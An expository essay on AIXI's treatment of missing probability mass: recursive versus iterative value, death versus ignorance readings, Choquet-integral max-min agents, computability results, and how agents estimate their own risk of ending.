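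Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that M_norm's probability for the repeated bits converges to 1. The same holds for the bits predicted by any computable rule that predicts only some of the bits and is always right about those. In classification, for example, a stream might consist of pictures of letters, each followed by the code for that letter. The code follows from the picture by a fairly simple rule, but there is no reason to suppose that the pictures come from a simple or even computable source.

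The proof bounds the combined weight of the programs that print the sequence correctly up to a predicted bit and then get that bit wrong. Since the rule is computable, one can watch each program's output and cut it off at the first mistake. The programs then behave like ones that print a single finite string and halt, so their combined weight is at most a constant times m(x), the chance that a random program prints the string x and nothing else. Along any infinite sequence, m(x) becomes negligible compared with M(x), the chance that the output begins with x, so the wrong bit's share of the probability goes to zero.

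Plain M can fail on the very same kind of sequence. Lattimore and Hutter's team first construct a string z after which M expects almost nothing further:

1. Fix a number n, start with the empty string, and approximate M from below.
2. Whenever the approximation shows that M(zb) exceeds 2^(−n) for some bit b, add the opposite bit to z.
3. Each addition gives up more than 2^(−n) of the probability, so the additions must stop. From then on M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^(−n).

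A short program that contains n can carry out this procedure, print z, and then keep searching without printing anything more. M(z) is therefore at least about 2^(−K(n)). Here K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, and it grows no faster than twice the logarithm of n. The share of M(z) that belongs to any continuation is at most about 2^(1−n+K(n)), which tends to zero as n grows. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and double every bit to get an endless sequence on which M's probability for the even-numbered bits does not converge to 1.

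On this sequence, M's probability for the wrong bit is never higher than M_norm's, which tends to zero. The shortfall is missing mass, which exceeds some fixed positive amount infinitely often. If we read missing mass as a chance of death, M infinitely often assigns death a probability above that amount, on a sequence that never stops. Predicting with M_norm instead is no harder in terms of computability, since the next-bit probabilities of both are limit computable.

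The 2011 proof had a gap, because it relied on an unpublished result, privately communicated by four other mathematicians, to show that m(x) becomes negligible beside M(x). Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, found no public version of that result and gave a different proof that also shows how fast the errors shrink. They turn the problem into a game between two players who gradually assign probability to the branches of a tree. One player tries to put probability just off the pattern, and the other tries to have enough probability on the pattern at those points. A winning strategy for the second player gives an upper bound on the errors.

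The error at a predicted bit is the normalized probability of the wrong value. If a whole sequence is computable, its errors add up to at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of its shortest program. For selected bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the sum can be infinite, even in the simple case of repeated bits. But it grows slowly, staying below a constant times (log N)² · (log log N)² over the first N bits. If each error is raised to any fixed power above 1, the sum is finite. This proves that the errors tend to zero, for a class of patterns slightly narrower than that of the 2011 theorem.

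The bound is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, which makes it useless as a practical guarantee. For classification, the bound is polynomial if the classifier runs within a fixed time limit. A version of algorithmic probability that assigns probabilities only to the labels does better still, because even the plain sum of its errors is finite. It takes the inputs as given, much as AIXI takes its own actions as given.

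If the sum is infinite, the normalized predictor can come to assign probability close to one, at each step, to the next even bit fitting the pattern, yet assign probability zero to the pattern holding forever. Such sequences are rare in a strong sense, since every computable measure assigns probability zero to the set of them.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also qualify the case against plain M. The 2011 paper defines M through one kind of universal machine, while they allow any semimeasure that is maximal among those a program can approximate from below. They think M's failure carries over to some of these semimeasures but not all. If so, some choices of M don't have the defect that normalization is meant to fix.

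These theorems concern streams of bits, but an agent could meet the same situation if its observations were irregular while its rewards followed from them by a simple rule. The theorems concern a predictor's accuracy only on sequences that continue, since a sequence that has stopped has no next bit to predict. In the factorization above, they support using ν_norm to predict which percept comes next, but they give no reason to set the other factor, the chance that any percept comes, to 1 when the agent chooses an action. An agent could use M_norm to predict the next percept and a separate estimate of L(h,a) for whether one comes at all.

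### Rewards that an ending cancels

The recursive value counts the reward at step k whenever the history reaches step k. The iterative value adds up the rewards only at the end. For a horizon m, take every sequence of percepts from the present step t to step m, multiply its probability by its total discounted reward, and add up the results:

V_iter(h) = (1/Γₜ) · lim Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) · [γₜ rₜ + … + γₘ rₘ]

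where the limit is for m going to infinity and the policy supplies the actions. A history that ends at step 50 appears in none of the sums with m of 50 or more, so its first 49 rewards vanish from the limit.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, trace this definition to game-playing programs, which search a tree of moves and score the positions at its far end. The definition causes no problems when every branch reaches that end. The two definitions agree under a measure, where almost every history does so, but they can differ widely under a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter say that the iterative value "conditions on surviving forever".

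A small environment shows how much the recursive and iterative values can differ. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Action β gives a tiny reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The recursive value prefers α. The iterative value of α is 0, so the iterative agent chooses β however small ε is, giving up nearly all the available reward. Leike and Hutter therefore say that such an agent does not maximize expected reward.

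A policy's iterative value is the probability that its history never ends, multiplied by the expected reward if it never does. Adding c to every reward therefore changes the iterative value by c times that probability. Unlike the recursive value, which credits each step the agent survives, the iterative value gives no credit for histories that end. In the perilous environment, a policy that always takes the dangerous action survives forever with probability 0, so its iterative value is 0 whatever the action's reward, while the safe policy's is 1.

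### One risk, and then another

In the perilous environment with lower rewards, the safe action earns 0.25 and the dangerous one earns 1.25. Suppose an agent takes the dangerous action for the first k steps and the safe action from then on. With discounts of 2^(−t), it has a 2^(−k) chance of surviving forever, and if it does, its total discounted reward is 1.25 − 2^(−k).

| Risks at the start | Chance of lasting for ever | Reward if it lasts | Iterative value |
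|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1.125 | 0.14 |
| At every step | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

For one risk, the reward is 1/2 · 1.25 + 1/2 · 0.25 = 0.75, and half of that is 0.375. Delaying the risk lowers its value because later rewards count for less. So the best plan at the start is to take one risk immediately and then play safe.

If the agent takes the risk and survives, the definition now counts rewards from step 2 on, uses probabilities given the history so far, and divides by Γ₂, which is 1/2. If the agent takes another risk and then plays safe, the history has a 1/2 chance of lasting, in which case the agent collects 1/4 · 1.25 + 1/4 · 0.25 = 0.375. The value of this plan is (1/2 · 0.375)/(1/2) = 0.375. Playing safe from now on is worth (1/2 · 0.25)/(1/2) = 0.25. These are the same two values as at the start, so the agent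 takes another risk. It does this after every step it survives, each time planning to play safe afterwards, until the history ends. The policy it actually follows is therefore the one in the last row of the table, which ranks lowest by the agent's own standard.

The agent departs from its plan because the sum leaves out rewards already received. At the start, taking a second risk also endangers the reward from step 1, because an ending would cancel it. Once the agent has received that reward, the definition no longer treats it as something an ending could cancel. If the sum still included it, playing safe after step 1 would be worth 0.75 in total and taking a second risk 0.5, so the agent would keep to its plan.

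This also contradicts a claim about optimal policies. Leike and Hutter call a policy optimal if it attains the highest possible value after every history, and they state that every environment in their class has one. Here a policy that attains 0.375 at the start must play safe at step 2, and one that attains 0.375 at step 2 must not play safe then, so no policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but dividing the rewards here, 0.25 and 1.25, by 1.25 puts them in that range without changing any comparison. An agent can still follow the rule of picking the action with the highest optimal value at each step, but it then takes the risk every time.

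The iterative agent may be less cautious in practice than its definition suggests. With geometric discounting and positive rewards, it starts taking risks in this environment at the same ratio of dangerous to safe reward as the recursive agent, although they assign very different values to what follows.

The table's third column also shows that the definition only loosely "conditions" on survival. Conditioning usually means dividing by the chance of surviving. Each plan would then be worth the reward it gives if it lasts, and every additional risk would make it better, up to the plan that risks everything at every step, where the division would be by zero. An agent that conditioned on surviving for ever in this sense would ignore the danger, much as a normalized agent does. The iterative value leaves out the division, so a chance of ending still lowers a plan's value.

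Negative rewards reverse the rule. If the safe action gives −0.1 and the dangerous one −2, the recursive agent prefers the safe action. Under the iterative value, however, any plan that is certain to end eventually is worth 0, because the ending cancels all the losses before it, and 0 is higher than the value of any plan with a chance of lasting for ever. Such a plan is worth 0 no matter when the agent begins to take risks, so the iterative value gives no reason to start today rather than in a thousand steps.

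### How hard it is to find out that a history is endless

Leike and Hutter introduced the recursive value for an infinite horizon because of computability. They rank problems by the arithmetical hierarchy, which measures how much help an ordinary computer would need to solve them. At level 1 it needs none. At level 2 it can use an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. This is equivalent to limit computability, where a program's guesses eventually settle on the answer, so level 2 is the highest level an ordinary computer can approach. At level 3 the oracle determines whether the machines of level 2 halt, and higher levels continue the pattern.

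The table gives the levels that suffice to find an exactly optimal policy and to find one whose value is within a fixed small margin of the best.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative AIXI, infinite horizon | 4 | 3 |
| Iterative AIXI, fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Recursive AIXI, infinite horizon | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, a computable measure | 2 | 1 |

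Requiring an exactly optimal policy raises the level by one in each row, because of ties. If two actions have the same value, either will do, but a finite calculation may never reveal that the values are equal. Allowing a small margin removes this difficulty. Counting only endless histories raises the level for iterative AIXI by one more, and for at least one universal machine this increase is unavoidable, because no policy within a certain margin of the best is limit computable.

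To prove this, Leike and Hutter use an environment with a fork. One action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step for ever. The other gives 1 at every step, but the history ends at the first failure in an endless series of searches. Under the iterative value, the second action is worth 1 if all the searches succeed and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to determine whether infinitely many searches all succeed, when each one may run for ever. Checking finitely many searches is not enough, because a failure at step one million cancels the reward from step 1.

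Under the recursive value, rewards received before a failure still count. Once the remaining discount is small enough, the success or failure of later searches barely affects the value, so the agent needs to know the outcomes of only finitely many searches. A program can guess that each of these searches will fail and revise its guess if one succeeds. The guesses eventually settle, which is enough for limit computability.

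Leike and Hutter explicitly decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to suppose that an environment might end. They favour the recursive value because it counts every reward the agent receives and because programs can approximate it. The recursive value also assigns zero to the time after an ending, which they do not defend separately. Their proof assumes that rewards are never negative, and under that assumption the zero makes an ending the worst thing that can happen to the agent.

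## Missing mass as ignorance instead of death

A default reward of 0 makes sense if the agent dies when its percepts end. Cole Wyeth doubts that this is usually the case, and Wyeth and Hutter write in their paper on value under ignorance that they know of no strong argument for assuming it. On their alternative reading, some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next. If it then prepares for the worst, it avoids missing mass whatever the sign of its rewards.

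### Endings without damage, and damage without endings

Wyeth's first objection is that programs tend to stop after histories that are simple to describe. Some of these histories may end with the destruction of the machine, but many have nothing to do with it. A program that prints the history x and then stops has to contain a description of x, and together such programs have a weight of at least about 2^(−K(x)), where K is the shortest description length, as before. Suppose an agent has received the same percept at every step. A program might need 10 bits to specify that it stops after exactly 1,000,000 steps, and 20 bits for an arbitrary number of similar size, such as 734,291. The first program then has about a thousand times the weight of the second, although nothing in the agent's surroundings makes the millionth step more dangerous.

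Conversely, the second objection is that AIXI can expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. If an anvil is about to fall on its computer, a hypothesis might predict black images and rewards of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. That prediction has no missing probability mass, so whether the agent avoids the anvil depends on the rewards it predicts, not on the rule for missing mass.

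An older criticism holds that AIXI can't properly expect to die. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) has an imaginary defender of AIXI propose, among other repairs, including programs that halt and letting halting stand for death. Bensinger answers that a rule for halting makes a program more complicated, so after any long history, some program that predicts further percepts will be simpler than the program that predicts the same past and then nothing. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a series of implausible accidents while making toast, and asks how likely that person should think it is that the next attempt will end the universe.

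The argument works for programs that halt. Replacing the instruction to halt with an instruction to print zeros forever adds a few bits at most, so halting can never be far more probable than continuing. But in a comment below Bensinger's essay, Wyeth points out that some programs loop forever without printing anything more, and that such a program, which has no halt instruction to replace, can be the most plausible hypothesis. The string that Lattimore and colleagues built to defeat M is an extreme case, because nearly all the probability is missing after it. It also illustrates Wyeth's first objection, since an ending is almost certain even though there is no danger nearby.

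Bensinger also argues in the comments that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, so it can't represent a world that continues without AIXI. This reply doesn't address that point. In the same discussion, Wyeth reports that Hutter expects no trouble in practice, because the agent will see its own hand on camera as it writes and will form a model of its hardware from what it sees. Another reader imagines an AIXI that runs on machines in several cities. If someone destroys the one in New York, the camera there goes black and the motors stop responding, and the agent can learn to expect the same elsewhere. If these replies are right, AIXI learns about damage to its hardware from its percepts and stores that knowledge in its predictions about percepts, not in missing mass.

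### What happens when the agent predicts its own actions

One could try to make AIXI part of its own world by using a single universal mixture to predict both actions and percepts. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, the probability its predictor assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. Solomonoff normalization fixes this, and the normalized predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts.

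Normalization only redistributes missing mass, so the failure must come from missing mass rather than belief in a wrong percept. If missing mass meant death, joint AIXI would repeatedly assign a substantial probability to dying in a world that only copies its actions. This supports Wyeth, but only to a limited extent, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI may never choose them itself. Standard AIXI learns this environment because its mixture takes the actions as given.

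Meulemans and colleagues build agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If these hypotheses had missing mass, a history could end when the agent was due to act. That looks more like death than a missing percept does, but the percepts would end there too, and Bensinger's complaint about a world without the agent would still apply.

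Martin and colleagues make the best case for reading missing mass as death. They argue from the agent's perspective that once percepts stop, for whatever reason, the agent never acts again. This argument is hard to reject if the true environment has missing mass, and it fits AIμ, which knows the true environment.

Wyeth and Hutter distinguish two ways to interpret the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses. Taken literally, each program is a candidate account of how the percepts are produced, so where its output ends, the history ends. One can also treat the mixture as a practical way to pool predictions, none of which need be true. A program that stops producing output has then only stopped contributing predictions. The disagreement over whether missing mass means death is therefore about how literally to take the programs, which AIXI's definition doesn't settle.

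### A set of probabilities in place of one

If missing mass is ignorance, the 0.25 in the example with A and B is probability that the agent has not yet assigned to either percept. The theory of imprecise probability represents such ignorance with a credal set, a set of probability measures compatible with what the agent knows. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory of learning from such sets with Alex Appel, explains in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that with only two possible outcomes, an interval such as 0.3 to 0.45 replaces a single probability.

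The credal set of a semimeasure ν contains every ordinary probability measure p with

p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every set S of endless histories.

Wyeth and Hutter call this set the core of ν. The mass missing after a history x may be divided in any proportions, but only among continuations of x. In the example, the probability of A lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and that of B between 0.25 and 0.5. Solomonoff normalization gives A a probability of 2/3, and normalizing each hypothesis separately gives it 1/2, so both results are in the set. The measure mixture is outside the set because it gives B zero probability.

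Every measure in the set describes a history that goes on for ever. The agent is certain that the first percept will be A or B, so ν gives the two together a probability of 1, although their separate probabilities add up to 0.75. An ordinary expectation can't handle probabilities that fail to add up in this way. The Choquet integral can. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

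The integral of f adds up the probability ν(f ≥ b) that f is at least b, over all levels b above zero. If f can be negative, it also includes the integral of ν(f ≥ b) − 1 over the levels below zero. When ν is a measure, the result is the usual expectation.

Suppose that only the first percept matters, and that A brings a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.4. Both rewards are at least b for every level b up to 0.4, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 there. Between 0.4 and 1, only A's reward is high enough, so ν(f ≥ b) is 0.5. The Choquet integral is therefore 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7. The worst measure in the credal set assigns the whole missing quarter to B and has the same expectation, 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.7. The plain sum without the missing mass is 0.6, and normalization gives 0.8.

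The agreement is general. Wyeth and Hutter cite a theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler which implies that, for every bounded f, the Choquet integral over such a semimeasure equals the lowest expectation in its credal set:

∮ f dν = min ∫ f dp, over all p in the core of ν

An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral therefore follows a max-min rule. It chooses the policy whose worst expectation is highest.

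### The lowest reward that could follow

We find the worst expectation by moving the mass missing after each history to that history's worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter state this as Lemma 12, in which the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation over finite and endless histories, with each finite history valued at its worst endless continuation. If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation gives 0 at every step. A finite history is then worth exactly the rewards received so far, as under the recursive value (Theorem 11). For such rewards, the recursive agent behaves the same whether we describe it as expecting death or as expecting the worst.

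The two descriptions differ for other reward scales. Let m be the lowest reward considered possible. Missing mass now has a default reward of m, so each step adds a term L(h,a) · m to the recursive formula for V(h,a).

In the perilous environment, the risky policy earns 2 per step for an expected survival time of 1/3 of the total discount, and the remaining 2/3 goes to m:

V(always 2) = 2 · 1/3 + m · 2/3 = 2(1 + m)/3

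If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, then m = 1 and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The agent always takes the risk, because even the worst outcome gives a reward of 1, the same as the safe action. If a reward of 0 is also possible, then m = 0, the risky policy is worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe action. The agent is indifferent at m = 1/2.

| Rewards considered possible | Always 1 | Always 2, recursive value | Always 2, Choquet integral |
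|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −10, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | −6 |
| −2, −1 (first row minus 3) | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
| −3, −2, −1 (second row minus 3) | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward, including the lowest, lowers both Choquet values by 3 and doesn't change the choice, because every history in the credal set is infinite and so receives the whole constant. The recursive agent, in contrast, switches from safe to risky in the last row. Theorem 8, by which an agent with negative rewards seeks certain death, does not hold under the Choquet integral, because an action after which all the probability is missing is worth m, the lowest value any action can have.

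The range of rewards now plays the role that the zero point did. The first three rows describe the same environment, with the same two rewards and the same risk. They differ only in which other rewards the agent's designer has listed as possible, even if the agent never receives them. Suppose we reduce the chance of an ending to one in a thousand per step. The risky action still gives twice the reward, but the agent declines it if m is below about −500. A designer might add a very low reward to the list to make the agent cautious.

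The list doesn't have to reflect any evidence. The worst continuation may contain percepts that no surviving hypothesis predicts, and even actions that the agent would never take. However, m affects a choice only when the options differ in missing mass. If every policy has the same expected survival time, the term with m is the same for all of them, so it drops out of the comparison.

### Keeping to a plan

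Worst-case agents have trouble with new information. Kosoy explains on AXRP that the obvious way to update a credal set is to update every measure in it, but an agent that does this may abandon its own best plan. The plan hedges against several possible developments, and once one occurs, the agent ignores the others and reconsiders.

The example with A and B shows this. Suppose the agent can receive a reward only at the second step, and only if the first percept was B. After a B, it can either take a certain reward of 0.4 or bet, receiving 1 if the second percept is also B and 0 otherwise. At the start, ν assigns probability 0.25 to B and 0.125 to two Bs in a row. Planning to take the certain reward is worth 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.1, and planning to bet is worth 0.125, so the agent plans to bet.

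The agent then observes B. Some measures in the credal set had assigned the missing quarter of the probability to histories that begin with B and continue with A. Under the worst of these, the first B had probability 0.5, so a second B now has probability only 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. The agent therefore abandons its plan and takes the sure 0.4.

An agent that instead updates the semimeasure before forming the credal set assigns a second B a probability of at least 0.5 and keeps to the bet. Kosoy's general solution adds two numbers to each measure. One records the initial probability of the present branch, and the other records the expected utility in branches that did not occur. Wyeth and Hutter don't need these numbers because Lemma 12 gives each finite history a fixed utility. The agent then maximizes an ordinary expectation, so a plan that was best at the start stays best along every history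 that has positive probability under that plan.

### Approximating the value from below

The main formal advantage of the Choquet integral is that it is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can output rising lower bounds that converge to it. The universal mixture also has this property, but the mass missing after a history may not, because it is a difference between two probabilities. As a program improves its estimates of both, the estimated difference can rise or fall.

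The Choquet integral avoids this difference. An agent's guaranteed total is the lowest total discounted reward it could still end up with. If the discounts add up to 1, this starts at m, the minimum reward. Each percept with reward r then raises it by γₜ(r − m), which is never negative. A policy's value is therefore m plus the sum, over all histories, of the increase from the history's last percept times the estimated probability of reaching that history. This sum rises as the estimated probabilities rise.

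Theorem 16 in Wyeth and Hutter's paper extends this to goals other than reward. It covers any utility function on endless histories that is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. If ν is lower semicomputable, so is the highest Choquet value that any policy can reach, because a program can evaluate all policies in parallel and keep the highest lower bound found so far. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent without discounting might get a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. It should press eventually, since never pressing gives no reward, but pressing one step later is always better.

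The result fails for the death reading when rewards can be negative. If the rewards are −1 and 0, the recursive value is the negative of a quantity that programs can approach from below, so programs can approach the value itself from above but typically not from below. Programs can still approach the Choquet value from below, because one can add 1 to every reward, approximate the value, and then subtract 1.

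The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter already showed that programs can converge to nearly optimal policies for the recursive value, and Theorem 16 doesn't improve on that, though it can help to prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, converges to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also note that a Choquet integral always gives a finite history the utility of its worst continuation, whereas under the death reading a designer may give it any utility, such as a bonus for ending early. And while being easy to approximate is a reason to prefer one formula for value over another, it isn't evidence that missing mass is ignorance.

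### Whether to assume the worst

Wyeth and Hutter concede that their reading does not by itself justify pessimism. Someone who doesn't know what comes next has no obvious reason to expect something bad. Wyeth is more committed to the idea that missing mass is imprecise than to any worst-case rule, and he takes the success of Solomonoff normalization at predicting selected bits as support for that idea. If the missing mass is unassigned, giving it to the programs that still make predictions should help. But on a sequence that continues, any probability given to an ending is wasted, so normalization would help just as much if the missing mass were a real chance of death.

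*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to attend to bad scenarios. One is ambiguity aversion, which says that when we can't assign sharp probabilities, we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which says that worse scenarios deserve more attention because they are worse. The Choquet agent has only the first motive. If we replace the missing mass in the perilous environment with an explicit death percept that gives a reward of 0, the probabilities are sharp and the agent takes a plain expectation. Including −10 in the list of possible rewards then makes no difference.

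*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay against the max-min rule, uses a game to object to this feature. A player faces one of two boxes and doesn't know which. Each box offers a choice between a gamble and a sure gain. The gamble has a 99 percent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise pays $99,300 in the first box and $99,500 in the second, for expected gains of $3 and $5. The sure gain is $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. The worst expectation is $3 for the gamble and $2 for the sure gain, so a max-min player gambles and almost certainly loses $1,000. The rule guards against uncertainty about the box but judges every other risk by its expected value.

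A defender of pessimism could reply that AIXI steers toward good outcomes by predicting them, so it can't steer where it has no predictions. Outcomes there should be about average for outcomes that nobody has arranged, and therefore worse than what the agent could otherwise achieve. This supports a default reward below the agent's usual one, but hardly the lowest conceivable. If the possible rewards in the perilous environment are 0, 1 and 2, and we set the default to their average of 1, the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent still takes the risk. The argument also assumes that nothing else in the environment is steering events for or against the agent.

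Kosoy's defence starts from the fact that an agent can work only with hypotheses it can compute, so an ordinary Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is no more complex than those hypotheses. On AXRP she calls this a "dogmatic belief", and a false one. A credal set lets the agent make predictions about only part of the world. For example, one hypothesis might be that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is zero, with no prediction for the even-numbered bits, which may follow no computable rule. If the agent averaged over the measures in this set, it would get a single measure again, with definite predictions about bits it knows nothing about. Instead, it assumes the worst, but only within each hypothesis, and weighs the hypotheses against one another by ordinary probabilities. If one of them limits the chance of a sudden disaster, and the world conforms to it, the agent can learn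 this and stop preparing for the disaster.

This is a good argument against averaging, but it is less clear that it requires the minimum, since other rules also avoid averaging. The argument also fits AIXI only loosely. Kosoy's hypotheses can leave some bits open and predict the rest, whereas a program that stops producing output leaves every later bit open. It stops because of how it computes, which may have nothing to do with which parts of the world are hard to predict.

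Kosoy's framework represents a program that stops producing output as the set of all continuations, and the minimum over that set is the lowest possible utility. She uses the empty set for an event that a hypothesis rules out as contradictory, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite. An agent that instead took the end of a program's output to mean that no continuation is possible, and applied Kosoy's empty-set convention, would seek that end above everything else.

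Between the extremes lies the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the worst expectation with the best. The worst gets a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α. With possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the risky policy in the perilous environment has a worst expectation of 2/3 and a best expectation of 2. Its value is

α · 2/3 + (1 − α) · 2 = 2 − 4α/3

The safe policy is worth 1, so the agent plays safe only if α is greater than 3/4. Adding a constant to every reward again doesn't change its choice, but both the lowest and highest possible rewards now affect it.

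The universal mixture may already behave a little like this rule. Suppose a history has a short description and the utility function is simple enough for a program to work out the worst continuation. Then a short program can reproduce the history and deliver that continuation, and it has considerable weight in the mixture. An equally short program can deliver the best continuation. Both programs give their probability to definite percepts, so the agent counts them in its ordinary expectation before applying any rule for missing mass.

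A mixed rule is also less of an alternative to worst-case reasoning than it seems, because a max-min agent with a narrower credal set can make the same choice. To construct that set, we find the measure in the original set under which the mixed rule's recommended action does best. We then blend every measure in the original set with this one, giving weight α to the former and 1 − α to the latter. The recommended action's worst expectation over the new set is exactly its Hurwicz value, and no other action has a higher worst expectation. How cautious a max-min agent is therefore depends on how wide a set it starts with.

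## What an agent learns about its own risk of ending

The rules for valuing missing mass take its size as given, but AIXI has to estimate that size from experience. Every percept AIXI receives shows that the history has continued, so it can never observe an ending. Martin and colleagues proved three theorems about this estimate. They interpret missing mass as a chance of death, but the theorems concern only probabilities and hold under any interpretation. Here, "risk" means the missing mass of the true environment μ, and "estimated risk" means the missing mass of AIXI's mixture ξ.

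### Belief after each survived step

Theorem 9 covers safe environments, in which no probability mass is ever missing. If μ is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated risk goes to zero with probability one, whatever actions it takes, because ξ's probability for each possible next percept converges to μ's. Since μ's probabilities add up to one, the sum of ξ's probabilities converges to one too.

Theorem 10 compares a risky environment μ with its normalized version μ_norm, which gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but never ends. AIXI needs to have both among its hypotheses, as it does whenever μ is computable. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of μ against μ_norm by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. By the factorization behind Solomonoff normalization, this ratio is 1 − L(h,a), whichever percept it was. After t steps with risks L₁, L₂, …, Lₜ,

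odds of μ against μ_norm = starting odds · (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂) … (1 − Lₜ)

No factor exceeds 1, so the odds never rise, and they fall at every step that carried a real risk.

Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two hypotheses that differ only in the risk that each step is the last. The risk is 10 percent under one hypothesis and zero under the other.

| Steps survived | Odds of risk against no risk | Belief in the risk | Estimated risk at the next step |
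|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the risk is real, it is still 10 percent in every row. A greater risk would make the agent more confident of its safety after it survived the same number of steps. If the first hypothesis had put the risk at 50 percent per step, surviving 20 steps would have lowered the estimate to about one in two million. If it had put the risk at 1 percent, the estimate would still be 0.45 percent, close to its starting value.

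Theorem 11 extends this to the full mixture. If μ is computable and risky, then with μ-probability one, AIXI's estimated risk goes to zero on the path it takes.

### A correct update with a misleading result

Martin and colleagues explain the drift as an observation selection effect. Only the end of the history could raise the odds of μ against μ_norm, and the agent can't update after its history has ended.

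*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) remarks that an agent that follows Bayes' rule normally can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. This holds in the example only if we count the ending as an outcome. At the first step, the agent has a 95 percent chance of surviving, which lowers its belief in the risk from 50 to about 47.4 percent, and a 5 percent chance of ending, which would raise that belief to 100 percent. The probability-weighted average is 50 percent, but only the first update can ever take place.

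Philosophers and risk analysts have argued about the same effect in Earth's history. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have left no observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, whether or not we could have had different evidence. If every supervolcanic eruption were fatal, a long history without one would still be good evidence that eruptions are rare. An observer on Mars, who would have survived an eruption, should draw the same conclusion from the same record.

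We can check this by counting agents. Suppose an engineer starts 1,000 agents in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one. After 20 steps, about 122 of the first group are still running, along with all of the second. About 11 percent of the survivors are therefore in the risky environment, which matches the probability that each survivor assigns to being there. The update is exactly right for the survivors as a group, but the 122 in the risky environment all estimate a 1.1 percent risk of ending per step when their actual risk is 10 percent. Thomas therefore seems to me right about what a survivor should believe, even though every survivor in the risky environment underestimates its danger.

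The engineer can learn more about the risk of ending than any of the agents can by counting the 878 that stopped, but only if the engineer kept track of them. Thomas contrasts two researchers studying the same centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. The first sought them out as centenarians, and so learns nothing about the diet from their age. The second chose them when they were young, and so can learn from how long they lived. Like the first researcher, an engineer who examines only the agents still running learns nothing about the risk from their survival.

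### When the risk never lets up

Taken literally, Theorem 11 implies almost nothing about AIXI under a constant risk, though it seems to show that AIXI becomes certain of its survival even then. With a 10 percent risk at every step, the chance of lasting t steps is 0.9ᵗ, which goes to zero, so endless histories have probability zero. Any statement about what happens on endless histories then holds with μ-probability one, including the statement that the estimated risk goes to 100 percent.

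The proof has the same gap. It sums the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm, each weighted by μ's probability of surviving that long, and shows that the total is finite. But with a constant risk of 10 percent, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10, so the total would be finite for any predictor, even one that always put the risk at 5 percent.

If endless survival has a positive probability, the true risk of ending fades to zero on almost every endless history. Wyeth and Hutter prove that μ corresponds to exactly one distribution over finite and endless histories together. Under this distribution, the chance that the history ends at some point is the sum, over all steps, of the chance of reaching the step times the risk of ending there. That sum can't exceed 1, so on almost every endless history the risks have a finite sum and must approach zero.

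For example, if the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 1/2 chance of lasting for ever. If it does, the odds of μ against μ_norm fall only by half, so an agent that began with equal belief in the two hypotheses ends up giving μ a probability of 1/3. Its estimated risk still goes to zero, which is correct because the risk under μ also goes to zero. Martin and colleagues summarize their result as holding regardless of the true probability of death, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover any case in which the estimate goes to zero and the risk remains.

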